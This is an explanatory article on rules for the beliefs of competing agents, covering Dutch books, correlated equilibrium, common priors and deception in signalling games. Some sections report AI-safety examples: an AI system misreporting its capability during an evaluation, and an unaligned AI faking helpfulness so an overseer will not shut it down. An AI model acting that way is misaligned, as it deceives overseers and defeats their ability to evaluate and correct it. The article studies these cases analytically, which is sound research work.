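# Rules for the beliefs of competing reasoners in multi-agent systems

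## What a rule on belief is, and why competition matters to it

A rule on belief is a condition that an agent's beliefs must meet. In game theory, logic and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes, forms beliefs and chooses between actions, whether a person, a firm or a program. Typical rules require that the agent's probabilities add up to one, that it change them in a set way when evidence arrives, or that it assign a probability above zero to what its opponents will actually do. Theorists adopt such rules because a theory of choice predicts very little without them. Most actions would be sensible under some belief, however odd.

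Many of these rules make good sense for a single reasoner who faces dice, weather or a faulty instrument, none of which depends on what the reasoner believes. But a rival may earn more when the reasoner is wrong, which would give it a motive to mislead the reasoner. A rival who also knows which rule the reasoner follows can work out in advance which words or moves will work.

### A seller, a buyer and the basic terms

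A small trading game can introduce the vocabulary. A seller has one item, which is good with probability 0.3 and bad otherwise. The seller knows which it is and wants to sell it either way. The buyer hears the seller say "good" or "bad" and then buys or declines. The buyer gains 1 from buying a good item, loses 1 from buying a bad one, and gets 0 from declining.

A belief is what an agent takes to be true, or the probability it gives to a claim. Unlike knowledge, a belief can be false. For example, a buyer can believe, but not know, that a bad item is good. Logicians write knowledge and belief as operators, K for "knows" and B for "believes", each with the agent's name attached. Albrecht and Stone (2017) explain in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that these operators can be nested, so one formula can express that agent i knows that agent j knows that i knows something.

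Probability measures how strongly an agent believes a claim. A buyer who has heard nothing gives "the item is good" a probability of 0.3, expects a payoff of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from a purchase, and declines.

Bayes' rule tells the agent how to move from one probability to the next. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose a mechanic with no stake in the sale passes 90% of good items and 20% of bad ones. After a pass, the probability that the item is good rises from 0.3 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, and buying becomes worthwhile. The calculation requires knowing how often the evidence appears when the claim is true and how often it appears when the claim is false. The mechanic's rates depend on skill, but the seller chooses theirs and may do so based on what the buyer will conclude. The buyer therefore needs more than this formula to work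 out what to believe when some sellers lie and others do not.

The trading game involves private information, since the seller has seen something that the buyer has not. The economist John Harsanyi developed the standard treatment of such games in the 1960s. He gave each player a type, which covers everything private about the player that matters to the game: its payoffs, information and beliefs. Here the seller has two types, one with a good item and one with a bad item. Uncertainty about the game then becomes uncertainty about the other player's type. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, point out that Harsanyi's method also relies on a common prior, a single distribution that every player conditions on its private information to form its beliefs.

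Types include beliefs because players form beliefs about one another's beliefs, called higher-order beliefs. A seller who thinks a buyer believes whatever sellers say has one, and a buyer who suspects the seller of thinking this has one a level higher. To represent these beliefs, Foxabbott and colleagues start from multi-agent influence diagrams, which are graphs that show what each agent observes, decides and gains. They pair every possible diagram with each agent's probabilities over a set of such pairs, so beliefs can nest without end. Their only rule for these probabilities is that each agent is certain of its own beliefs. They do not require the beliefs to be true, or different agents' beliefs to be consistent with one another.

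### Three uses of one rule

A designer may require the agent being built to follow a rule on belief. To predict how agents will behave, a theorist may assume that they follow it, and an agent may assume the same of its opponents when it decides what to do. The rule can be worded the same way in all three cases, but the consequences of getting it wrong are quite different.

One possible rule is that everyone holds the same, correct view of the game. Any designer would want their own agent's view to be correct, even if no one can guarantee it. Ordinary influence diagrams include the whole rule as an assumption, and Foxabbott and colleagues give a case in which it leads to a false prediction. In their example, a human is testing whether an AI system reports its capability honestly. Capability is high with probability 0.1, and both parties can see it. The human gains 1 from deploying an honest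 system, loses 5 from deploying a dishonest one, and gets 0 from deploying nothing. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. Honest reporting, followed by deployment, is a Nash equilibrium of this game because neither side could do better by changing its own policy alone.

The system, however, mistakes the exercise for a test of dangerous capabilities. It believes that the human cannot see its capability directly and wants to deploy only a weak system, and that the human sees the game in the same way. So when its capability is high, it reports "low". The human sees the lie and refuses to deploy it. This outcome is not an equilibrium of either the real game or the one the system imagines, so a theorist who analysed either diagram alone would miss it. Because the system assumes a shared view, it receives −1 instead of 1 whenever its capability is high. It reasoned soundly from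 mistaken beliefs about the game and about what the human believed the game to be.

Rationality shows a milder version of the same split. An agent is rational if it chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given its own beliefs. Nearly all designers would want this of their own agent, but assuming it of an opponent can mean missing chances to exploit the opponent's mistakes. Early chess programs planned against a flawless, worst-case opponent, and Albrecht and Stone recount how researchers then found that programs could do better by using knowledge of real players' weaknesses. The cautious assumption made the programs less successful than they could have been, but it did not expose them to tricks. Albrecht and Stone also describe a simplification that is riskier in competition, which is to assume that the opponent always does the same thing after the same history. This makes the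 opponent much easier to learn, because decision trees and similar structures can then fit its behaviour. It also rules out an opponent who makes mistakes or who randomises on purpose, as a poker player does when bluffing.

How theorists use a rule also matters in practice. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for work on how well proposals for controlling AI systems hold up when the modelling assumptions change, and on which solution concepts (the definitions, like Nash equilibrium, that pick out the expected outcomes of a game) suit interactions between such systems. Rules on belief deserve the caution that the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* applies to the properties of agents. It does not call any property good or bad in itself, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on the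 setting in which it is deployed.

### What counts as deception

Showing that a rival exploits a rule by deceiving the agent that follows it requires a definition of deception that does not depend on reading minds. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) starts from a philosophical definition, in which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one does not believe to be true. The paper translates this definition into structural causal games, which are influence diagrams whose arrows represent causes, so that one can ask what an agent would have done had it known more.

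Each ingredient gets a test on behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false. It intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting as it did; had the effect already been in place, it would have chosen otherwise. A signaller S then deceives a target T about a proposition when three conditions hold:

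1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and the proposition is false.
3. S does not believe the proposition.

The main example is a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this and then attacks or holds back. The signaller gets 2 for escaping attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or holding back against a strong one, and 0 otherwise. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller therefore gets 2 by defending, whereas it would get 1 by retreating. It defends to prevent the attack, since it would retreat and get 3 if the target were never going to attack. The target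 acts exactly as if it knew the signaller was strong, which is false one time in ten. All three conditions therefore hold.

Condition 1 excludes noise. If a submarine crew honestly reports the position of a minefield but the message arrives garbled, the receiving crew forms a false belief that nobody intended. Condition 3 excludes honest error, such as a wrong call made in good faith by a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate. Condition 3 also covers more than lying. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, in *On the Logic of Lying*, follow Augustine in treating a lie as something the speaker believes to be false and says with intent to deceive. Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, separates the liar, who has access to the truth, from the bullshitter, who makes claims without proper knowledge. A seller who calls an item good without ever having looked at it does not believe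 it to be bad. That seller can still deceive under the definition of Ward and colleagues, because not believing the claim is enough.

The behavioural test for belief can give odd results. The signaller in the war game defends whatever its type, so its action does not respond to its strength, and by this test it never believes itself strong, even when it is strong and can observe this. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not reveal beliefs and intentions, and that treating belief as all or nothing is coarser than measuring it by degree. The second point matters here because the target "believes" the signaller to be strong, yet the probability that justifies its restraint is 0.9, which is exactly right. The target is deceived one time in ten and still averages 0.9, the same as it would get by ignoring the signal and never attacking. An agent can therefore have accurate probabilities,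 act well on them, and still be deceived occasionally. An exploited agent fares worse, because the way it forms its beliefs leaves it with a lower payoff than if it had not listened.

Experimenters may measure outcomes rather than beliefs. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies language models playing the hidden-role game Among Us. It treats deception as an action that shifts other agents' beliefs and votes, and measures how deception affects who wins.

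### From harmless to exploitable

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, an earlier paper by the same team (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), contains a game in which a useful belief rule becomes worthless even though the rule itself stays the same. An AI system is either aligned with human wishes or not, with equal probability, and only the system knows which. It chooses whether to help humans, and a human overseer then decides whether to shut it down. The system gains 1 if its action matches its type, which means helping if it is aligned and not helping if it isn't, and loses 1 otherwise. It also gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if it is shut down. The overseer gains 1 for a correct decision and loses 1 for a wrong one.

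Suppose the overseer follows the rule that any system that helps is aligned. If aligned systems help and unaligned ones refuse, the rule is never wrong and the overseer gets 1 every time. But an unaligned system that knows the rule will help, because it gets 9 if it helps and stays on, and −9 if it refuses and faces shutdown. Every system then helps, the overseer shuts none of them down, and its average payoff falls to 0. This pair of policies is an equilibrium. Helpful behaviour no longer carries any information about whether a system is aligned, so the overseer cannot raise its payoff by reacting differently to what it sees.

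The same thing happens in the trading game. A credulous buyer takes messages at face value: on hearing "good" it becomes certain that the item is good and buys. A second buyer ignores messages, stays at 0.3 and always declines. Their average payoffs per encounter depend on who is selling:

| Buyer | Sellers tell the truth | Every seller says "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the message at face value | 0.3 | −0.4 |
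| Ignores the message | 0 | 0 |

When sellers are truthful, the credulous buyer buys only good items and does better than a buyer who ignores what sellers say. When bad sellers also say "good", the credulous buyer buys everything and loses 0.4 per encounter on average, though it expects to gain 1 each time. Each sale of a bad item counts as deception, because the buyer acts as though it knew the item was good and would have declined had it known otherwise, while the seller has seen the item and does not believe it is good. The seller's intention is less clear, because saying "good" carries no penalty and a seller already sure of the sale might say it anyway. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) covers this case with a looser definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to choose another policy were that outcome guaranteed.

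In both games, anyone who knows the rule an agent uses to draw conclusions from what it sees can work out how to lead it to a given conclusion. A partner can use this to inform the agent, and a rival can use it to mislead the agent. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) reports both uses in agents that learned to play Avalon, a board game in which a hidden minority works against a loyal majority. The learning agent predicts how each observer will update its beliefs and plans its moves several updates ahead. When it looked at least three updates ahead, it clearly beat a standard reinforcement-learning method, and it used the same predictions to deceive adversaries and coordinate with allies. The advantage was slight in settings where roles kept resetting and actions revealed little, which suggests that a rival gains most when players keep their identities and have many opportunities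 to communicate.

Refusing to listen is safe, but it gives up the 0.3 that honest sellers offer. Direct observation does better where it is possible. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, nobody has an incentive to deceive an agent about something that the agent itself observes, and a buyer who can inspect the item has no need to trust anyone. Where inspection is impossible, the buyer needs rules that let it learn from others without handing them control of what it believes. The main candidates are these:

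- Coherence: no set of bets that the agent would accept guarantees it a loss, and, for several players together, no outsider can profit for certain from the bets they accept between them.
- Common prior: everyone's beliefs come from one shared distribution, and differ only because people have seen different things.
- Truth, consistency and introspection: what an agent believes is true, its beliefs do not contradict one another, and it knows what it believes.
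- Allowance for motive: an agent weighs a message by the reasons its sender had for sending it.
- Belief in rationality: an agent takes its opponents to be rational, and holds on to that view for as long as their moves permit.
- Limited depth: an agent models what others think about what others think, but only to a fixed number of levels.
- Grain of truth: an agent gives positive probability to what its opponents in fact do.
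- Calibration: of the events to which an agent gives probability p, a fraction p occur.
- Low regret: looking back, an agent could not have earned much more by following some alternative rule of action.

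## Coherent probabilities, for one reasoner and for several

The oldest argument that beliefs should behave like probabilities is about betting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the argument only in passing in his essay "Truth and Probability". The statistician Bruno de Finetti later used it to define coherent belief.

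Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to "my rival will attack" and 0.5 to "my rival will not attack". If these numbers are the prices it considers fair for tickets that pay 1 when the claim is true, it will pay 1.1 for the pair. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so a bookmaker who sells both to the agent makes 0.1 whatever the rival does. If the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker could instead buy both tickets from the agent for 0.9 and collect 1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

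De Finetti proved that anyone whose prices break a basic rule of probability is open to a Dutch book. The rules are that no probability is negative, that certain truths get probability 1, and that the probabilities of incompatible claims add up. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets can form a Dutch book if the prices obey these rules. Other philosophers have used arguments of the same form to defend updating by Bayes' rule.

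It is less clear what the threat of a sure loss proves. An incoherent agent can keep its money by refusing to bet, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of every bet would give it a sure gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that incoherence is most closely linked to real losses when the agent has to bet and the other party is trying to make as much money as possible. An agent in a competitive game is often in roughly that position, because each of its actions, including doing nothing, is a gamble on what the others will do.

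Coherence can also be too strict a requirement. An agent that cannot tell whether a long mathematical claim is true might sensibly give it probability 0.5, but if the claim is a logical truth, any probability below 1 exposes the agent to a sure loss. Partly for this reason, theorists have proposed weaker betting rules for reasoners with limited computing power.

### Coherent and still wrong

Coherence requires an agent's probabilities to be consistent with each other, but not to match the facts. The credulous buyer in the trading game gives probability 0.3 to a good item that the seller calls good, 0.7 to a bad item that the seller calls bad, and 0 to a bad item that the seller calls good. These probabilities add up to one, and no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against the buyer. The buyer still loses money on average once every seller says "good", because its beliefs about sellers are consistent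 but wrong.

Two coherent agents can also be wrong about each other at the same time. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Row picks a row, Column picks a column, and the table shows Row's payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Centre | −2 | 9 | −9 |
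| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Top guarantees Row at least 1, and Left guarantees that Column loses no more than 1. But suppose Row thinks that Column will play Middle with probability 2/3 and Right with probability 1/3. Centre is then worth 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3 to Row, against 2 for Top, so Row plays Centre. Column gives probability 2/3 to Bottom and 1/3 to Centre, which makes Middle worth 3 to Column and better than Left. Both players are coherent and rational given their beliefs, yet each expects to gain 3 in a zero-sum game.

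A deceiver can exploit this. If Column can lead Row to expect Middle, perhaps by a feint, Row plays Centre, Column plays Right, and Row loses 9 in a game where it could have guaranteed itself 1, even though its probabilities were coherent throughout.

### The bets that a choice reveals

Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, apply the same betting test to all the players together. A player who picks one action over another must expect to do at least as well from it. The player should therefore accept a bet that pays the difference between the two actions' payoffs, whatever that difference turns out to be. The bet applies only if the player picks the first action.

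An outside observer, who knows the payoffs but does not need to know what anyone believes, takes the other side of every bet. She decides how many units of each bet to take, and the players learn her decision from sealed envelopes after they have acted. Nau and McCardle assume that everyone values money linearly, so the observer can add up gains and losses across players.

In the following game, each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's:

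| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If Row plays D, it accepts a bet that loses 2 when Column plays L (D earns 0 where U would have earned 2) and wins 1 when Column plays R. This bet is not a sure loss, and it is reasonable for anyone who gives L a probability of 1/3 or less. If Column plays R, it accepts a bet that is sure to lose 1, because L would have earned 1 more whatever Row did.

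Suppose the observer takes one unit of Row's bet and two units of Column's:

| Outcome | Row's bet | Column's bets | Players together |
|---|---|---|---|
| U and L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| U and R | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| D and L | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| D and R | +1 | −2 | −1 |

The observer never loses money overall, and she makes money whenever Row plays D or Column plays R. An outcome is jointly coherent if no choice of bet sizes lets the observer profit in that outcome without risking a loss in another. In this game, only the outcome where Row plays U and Column plays L is jointly coherent.

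No belief about Row could justify Column's R, so R fails even as an individual choice. Row's D is justified if Row believes that Column will probably blunder. Nau and McCardle therefore distinguish three levels of strictness. At the lowest, players avoid actions that are not a best response to any belief. At the next, they also avoid actions that make sense only if someone else breaks this rule, or expects someone to break it, and so on. The actions that survive are called correlated rationalisable. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) derives them from the assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge. The strictest level, joint coherence, excludes every riskless profit at the group's expense.

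Aumann's zero-sum game shows that the last two levels differ. Centre is a best response to Middle, Middle to Bottom, Bottom to Right, and Right to Centre, so reasoning about rationality alone never eliminates any of them. Suppose the observer takes one unit of each bet that compares a player's risky action with the safe one, which is Top for Row and Left for Column. If the players choose Centre and Middle, Row earns 9 but would have earned 2 with Top, so the observer pays Row 7. Column loses 9 but would have gained 2 with Left, so Column pays the observer 11. The observer keeps 4, as she does in all four outcomes where neither player chooses the safe action. She also profits if only one player chooses it. With the beliefs described above, both players expected to gain 1 from these bets.

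When Row plays D and Column plays R in the smaller game, Row wins both its bet and the game, and Column bears the loss. If Row has good evidence that Column is about to blunder, D is the right choice, and a loss to the group gives Row no reason to avoid it. Nau and McCardle's case for the stricter standard rests on a comparison with markets, where economists routinely assume that traders take any riskless profit available. That makes joint coherence more convincing as a prediction about players who understand one another well than as advice to a single player facing a particular opponent.

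### Correlated equilibrium

Nau and McCardle's main theorem is that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium, a concept that Aumann had introduced in 1974. Imagine a mediator who draws an outcome at random from a distribution π that everyone knows, and then privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. Formally, for every player i and every two of its actions j and k,

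Σₜ π(j, t) × [uᵢ(j, t) − uᵢ(k, t)] ≥ 0.

Here t runs over everything the other players might do, and uᵢ is player i's payoff. The inequality means that a player told to play j expects to do at least as well from j as from k, given what the instruction reveals about the others. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies these conditions. It is the special case of a correlated equilibrium in which an instruction to one player reveals nothing about what the others will do.

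Aumann illustrates the difference with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one driver yields. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so yielding has an expected payoff of 4 and daring 3.5. A driver told to dare knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 by daring instead of 6 by yielding. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5. The game's Nash equilibria give the drivers 2 and 7, 7 and 2, or about 4.67 each, and randomizing among them cannot give both drivers 5.

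The mediator is only a device for describing the distribution. Aumann's players need not receive instructions or toss coins, since the probabilities can represent what each player does not know about the others. One player's beliefs about the actions of two others can be correlated even if those two do not collude. For example, a third player may know that two others attended the same business school but not what it taught, and so expect them to act alike without being able to guess how.

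In the smaller betting game, the inequality for a Column told to play R instead of L is −π(U, R) − π(D, R) ≥ 0, so both probabilities must be zero. For a Row told to play D instead of U, the inequality is −2π(D, L) + π(D, R) ≥ 0. Since π(D, R) is zero, π(D, L) must be zero too. All the probability is therefore on (U, L), the only outcome where the observer could not profit.

The coefficients −2, +1 and −1 are the payoffs of the bets that Row and Column accepted, so each inequality requires one of those bets to have an expected value of at least zero under π. If π satisfies all the inequalities, any combination of the bets also has an expected value of at least zero. But a combination that never pays the players, and loses them money in an outcome with positive probability, would have a negative expected value. The observer therefore cannot have a riskless profit in any outcome to which π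 gives positive probability. Nau and McCardle prove the converse with a standard result about linear inequalities, of the kind that underlies linear programming. It implies that for each outcome, either some bet sizes give the observer a riskless profit in that outcome, or some correlated equilibrium gives it positive probability, but never both.

They also show that at least one outcome always passes. Once the observer has fixed the bet sizes, we can read the number of units she takes on "j instead of k" as how much probability she thinks the player should move from j to k. A player who keeps shifting probability this way eventually reaches a mixture in which the flow into each action equals the flow out. With that mixture, the player's bets cancel out on average whatever anyone else does. If all the players do this, the observer expects to win nothing, so she cannot win in every outcome.

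### Aumann's assumptions

Aumann derived correlated equilibrium in a different way, three years before Nau and McCardle. His model has a set of possible states of the world, each specifying everything relevant, including what every player does. Each player learns something about which state is true. Aumann assumes that the players share a common prior over the states and that each player is rational in every state. It follows that the players' actions, taken over all the states, form a correlated equilibrium.

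Whatever a player has learned, it expects its chosen action to do at least as well as any alternative. Averaging over all the situations in which the player chooses a given action produces the inequality for that action. The common prior ensures that all players take these averages with the same probabilities, so a single π satisfies every inequality. Without a common prior, each player has its own distribution, and the result is what Aumann calls a subjective correlated equilibrium. This condition excludes very little, and the two players who each expect to gain 3 from a zero-sum game satisfy it.

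The state of the world includes each player's own action, which may seem to deny the player a choice. Aumann replies that the model takes the view of an outsider who does not know what the players will choose. A player conditions on the information that leads it to act, and its own action appears in the model because the others are uncertain about it. Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, still objects to treating uncertainty about a rival's choice as missing information about a fact. He argues that players in such a model could not choose their strategies independently.

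Nau and McCardle assume only that players accept the bets implied by their choices and avoid outcomes where an outsider can profit without risk. They prove, without assuming the set of states or the common prior, that the players must act as if they shared a prior. The players do not have to know one another's probabilities, or even have exact probabilities of their own, as long as they can pick an action.

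The gain is partly methodological, because an observer can see which bets people accept but cannot see their priors. It does little to persuade anyone who finds a common prior implausible. When two players honestly disagree about how a game will go, the bets they accept may give an outsider a riskless profit, but someone who sees nothing irrational in the disagreement will not take that profit as a sign of irrationality. *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) likewise notes that Aumann's conclusion depends on the controversial assumption of a common prior.

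### Is Bayesian rationality enough?

Aumann's result and Nau and McCardle's both respond to an argument in Kadane and Larkey's *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). Kadane and Larkey argued that if players can assign probabilities to one another's actions, many of game theory's traditional distinctions seem unimportant, such as those between two-player and many-player games or between zero-sum and other games. They thought it mattered more whether people play a game once or repeatedly, presumably because repetition lets players learn about each other. As Aumann describes their position, Bayesian theory places no limits on what a player should expect of the others, so anyone who wants to know what to expect must turn to a field such as psychology.

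Harsanyi, who had introduced types into game theory, replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that this discards the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. Even when players do not expect full rationality, he thought, game theory can help them form reasonable expectations. Aumann adds that Kadane and Larkey overlooked that rational players must consider what others are thinking about them.

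Part of this dispute concerns what the players know. Under Kadane and Larkey's approach, Row may play D in the smaller betting game if Row gives R a probability of at least 2/3. Harsanyi's reply is decisive if Row knows that Column is rational, since a rational Column never plays R, but it is much weaker if Row has only watched Column play R many times.

But Harsanyi's extra information is not enough to guarantee equilibrium. In Aumann's zero-sum game, both players can be rational, know this about each other, know that they know it, and so on, and still choose Centre and Middle. To exclude that outcome, a theorist must also assume the common prior or the ban on riskless profits for outsiders. Kadane and Larkey were therefore right that Bayesian rationality does not by itself lead to equilibrium, but wrong if they meant that it permits any belief once players know that the others are rational.

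These games contain no private information, which most deception requires. Nau later extended joint coherence to games with private information in *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (1992). In those games, joint coherence supports a correlated version of Harsanyi's equilibrium, and the common prior is again a conclusion rather than an assumption.

Mariotti argues in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality* (1995) that two of the axioms usually used as a foundation for Bayesian decision theory conflict with some elementary principles of game theory. The axioms, from the statistician Leonard Savage, are ordering, under which an agent can rank all its options consistently, and dominance, under which it prefers an option that does better in every possible state of the world. Both are among the least controversial in Savage's set. Mariotti traces the conflict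 to Savage's separation of acts from states. The separation works well for weather, which does not depend on the options open to a farmer. In a game, however, the "state" includes an opponent's choice, which the opponent makes partly by working out what the agent will do with the options it has.

### Bets that change the game

The same difficulty affects any attempt to find out a player's beliefs by offering bets. In the war game described earlier, the target attacks only if it sees the signaller retreat. To learn how likely the signaller thinks an attack is, someone gives it a ticket that pays 5 if the target attacks. A weak signaller now gets 6 by retreating and 2 by defending, and a strong one gets 5 by retreating and 3 by defending, so both types retreat. The target then learns nothing from a retreat. Because nine signallers in ten are strong, it does better not to attack, so the equilibrium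 that the ticket was meant to measure no longer exists.

Aumann and Drèze raise this objection in general form in *Assessing Strategic Risk* (2009). They respond by defining a player's probabilities using only the strategies that the game already offers. These probabilities may not be unique, although the player's expected utilities are. Gilboa and Schmeidler also avoid adding bets in *A Derivation of Expected Utility Maximization in the Context of a Game*. They ask how a player would rank its strategies under each possible belief about the opponent, and derive the player's payoffs from those rankings. Their derivation shows how a player can maximise expected utility inside a game, but does not determine which belief the player should have.

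Bets on a player's own action can also change which action is best for the player. Suppose a player has three actions that it expects to be worth 10, 9 and 0, and learns in advance that the observer has taken one unit of the bet on the second action against the third. Choosing the second action would then bring 9 from the game and 9 from the bet, which is more than the 10 from the first action. Nau and McCardle's sealed envelopes prevent this only if the players cannot guess what is inside. Their two-by-two example avoids the problem even if the players can guess, because with only two actions the bets can only widen the gap between the better action and the worse one.

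Nau and McCardle warn that a player asked for exact odds would give away some of its private information by quoting its true probabilities, and might even reveal which action it had chosen. They suggest asking instead what the player would believe about the other players for each action it might take. In a competitive game, a player also has a reason to lie about its odds if a rival can see them.

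## The assumption of a common prior

Aumann assumed a common prior, while Nau and McCardle derived it. The prior can be stated in terms of types, as Harsanyi did, or states of the world, as Aumann did.

### Harsanyi's version and Aumann's

In Harsanyi's version, write πᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) for the probability that player i, when its type is tᵢ, gives to the others having types t₋ᵢ and the facts being θ. The players' beliefs are consistent if a single distribution φ yields all of them by conditioning:

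πᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) = φ(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ, θ) / φ(tᵢ), for every player i and every type tᵢ.

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) models two people who share one probability distribution p over states of the world, which also appear in his later model of correlated equilibrium. Each person has an information partition, which divides the states into cells. A person learns which cell contains the true state but cannot tell the states within that cell apart. The person's probability for an event is then the share of the cell's probability that falls inside the event.

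The two versions differ slightly if the players actually held beliefs before they learned their types. Morris (2020) points out in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* that Harsanyi's condition does not restrict how likely each player thought its own types were before learning them. Suppose the seller in the trading game expected a good item with probability 0.5 before looking, while the buyer expected one with probability 0.3. Once the seller has looked, its old estimate no longer affects its beliefs, so Harsanyi's condition holds even though the two began with different priors.

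### The agreement theorem

An event is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. With partitions, we can test this by starting from the true state and adding every state that either person cannot distinguish from it, then every state that either person cannot distinguish from those, repeating until there are none left to add. The event is common knowledge if it contains all the collected states.

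Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, here called a, b, c and d. The two people, here called Ann and Bob, are interested in an event that happens only in states a and d.

| True state | Ann's cell | Ann's probability | Bob's cell | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a, b | 1/2 | a, b, c | 1/3 |
| b | a, b | 1/2 | a, b, c | 1/3 |
| c | c, d | 1/2 | a, b, c | 1/3 |
| d | c, d | 1/2 | d | 1 |

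Suppose the true state is a. Ann knows that Bob's probability is 1/3, because it is 1/3 in both of the states she considers possible. Bob knows that hers is 1/2. They disagree, and each knows the other's probability, but the probabilities are not common knowledge, because Bob thinks the state might be c, and in c Ann would think it might be d, where Bob's probability would be 1.

Ann and Bob now announce their probabilities in turn. Ann says "one half", and Bob learns nothing because she would say it in every state. Bob says "one third", from which Ann learns that the state is not d. If the state were c, Ann would now know it, and her probability would drop to 0. So when she says "one half" again, Bob can rule out c. Only a and b remain, and his probability rises to 1/2.

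Aumann proved that people with the same prior must give an event the same probability if their probabilities for it are common knowledge. Let P be the set of states that the test above collects, starting from the true state. P consists of whole cells of Ann's partition. If her probability q is common knowledge, it is the same in each of these cells, so the event takes up a fraction q of each cell and therefore a fraction q of P. By the same reasoning, the event takes up a fraction r of P, where r is Bob's probability, so q = r.

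Aumann says that announcements make the probabilities common knowledge if the two people trust each other, and a deceiver can exploit that trust. Suppose the state is c and Bob wants Ann to believe in the event, so he says he is certain of it. Ann cannot tell c from d, so if she believes him, she wrongly becomes certain that the state is d. The lie fails in a and b, because Ann already knows in those states that Bob cannot have seen d. Ann can use the common prior to work out what an honest Bob would say in each state, but she can detect a lie only when her own information rules the statement out.

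### Why a willing partner is bad news

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey applied this reasoning to markets in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). According to *Events Concerning Knowledge*, they derived their result as a corollary of the agreement theorem. Their traders make every exchange they want and then receive private information. If it is then common knowledge that a further trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, no one can expect to gain from it, and traders who strictly dislike risk will not trade. The result requires only a weaker condition than a common prior, which Morris calls concordant beliefs in *Trade and Information*. Traders may disagree about the facts, but they must agree on how likely each signal is given the facts.

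Suppose Ann can buy a ticket from Bob for 0.4 that pays 1 if the event happens. In state a, Ann values the ticket at 1/2 and Bob values it at 1/3, so both seem to gain from the trade. If Ann had instead learned that the state was c or d, she would decline, because Bob would refuse to sell in d, where he knows the ticket will pay, and the ticket is worthless in c. Bob can therefore infer from Ann's willingness to buy that the state is a or b. This makes the ticket worth 1/2 to him, so he withdraws. At a price of exactly 1/2 they might still trade, but neither would expect to gain.

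People do seem to speculate against each other, and economists have had to explain why. *Events Concerning Knowledge* complains that many authors start from the no-trade theorem and then "spoil" the standard model in some respect so that trade can occur. One way to do this is to drop the assumption of a common prior.

### The betting test

Suppose one agent gives an event probability 0.7, another gives it 0.3, and they bet one unit at even odds, the first on the event and the second against it. Each expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 units. If both probabilities are common knowledge, the agents cannot have a common prior.

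Conversely, if agents do not have a common prior, some bet exists from which all of them expect to gain, whatever each has learned. *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) gives a short geometric proof for finite sets of states. The priors that could have led to an agent's beliefs in its various cells are the weighted averages of those beliefs. A common prior is a distribution that belongs to every agent's set of possible priors. With two agents, if the sets have no point in common, a flat surface can separate them. The coefficients of that surface are the payoffs of a bet that has a positive expected value for one agent and a negative one for the other, so the second agent expects to gain by taking the opposite side.

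Ann could have started from any prior that gives a the same probability as b, and c the same probability as d. Bob could have started from any prior that makes a, b and c equally likely. Only the prior that gives each state probability 1/4 fits both descriptions. In the example with 0.7 and 0.3, each agent has learned nothing, so each agent's set of possible priors is a single point, and the even-odds bet separates the two points.

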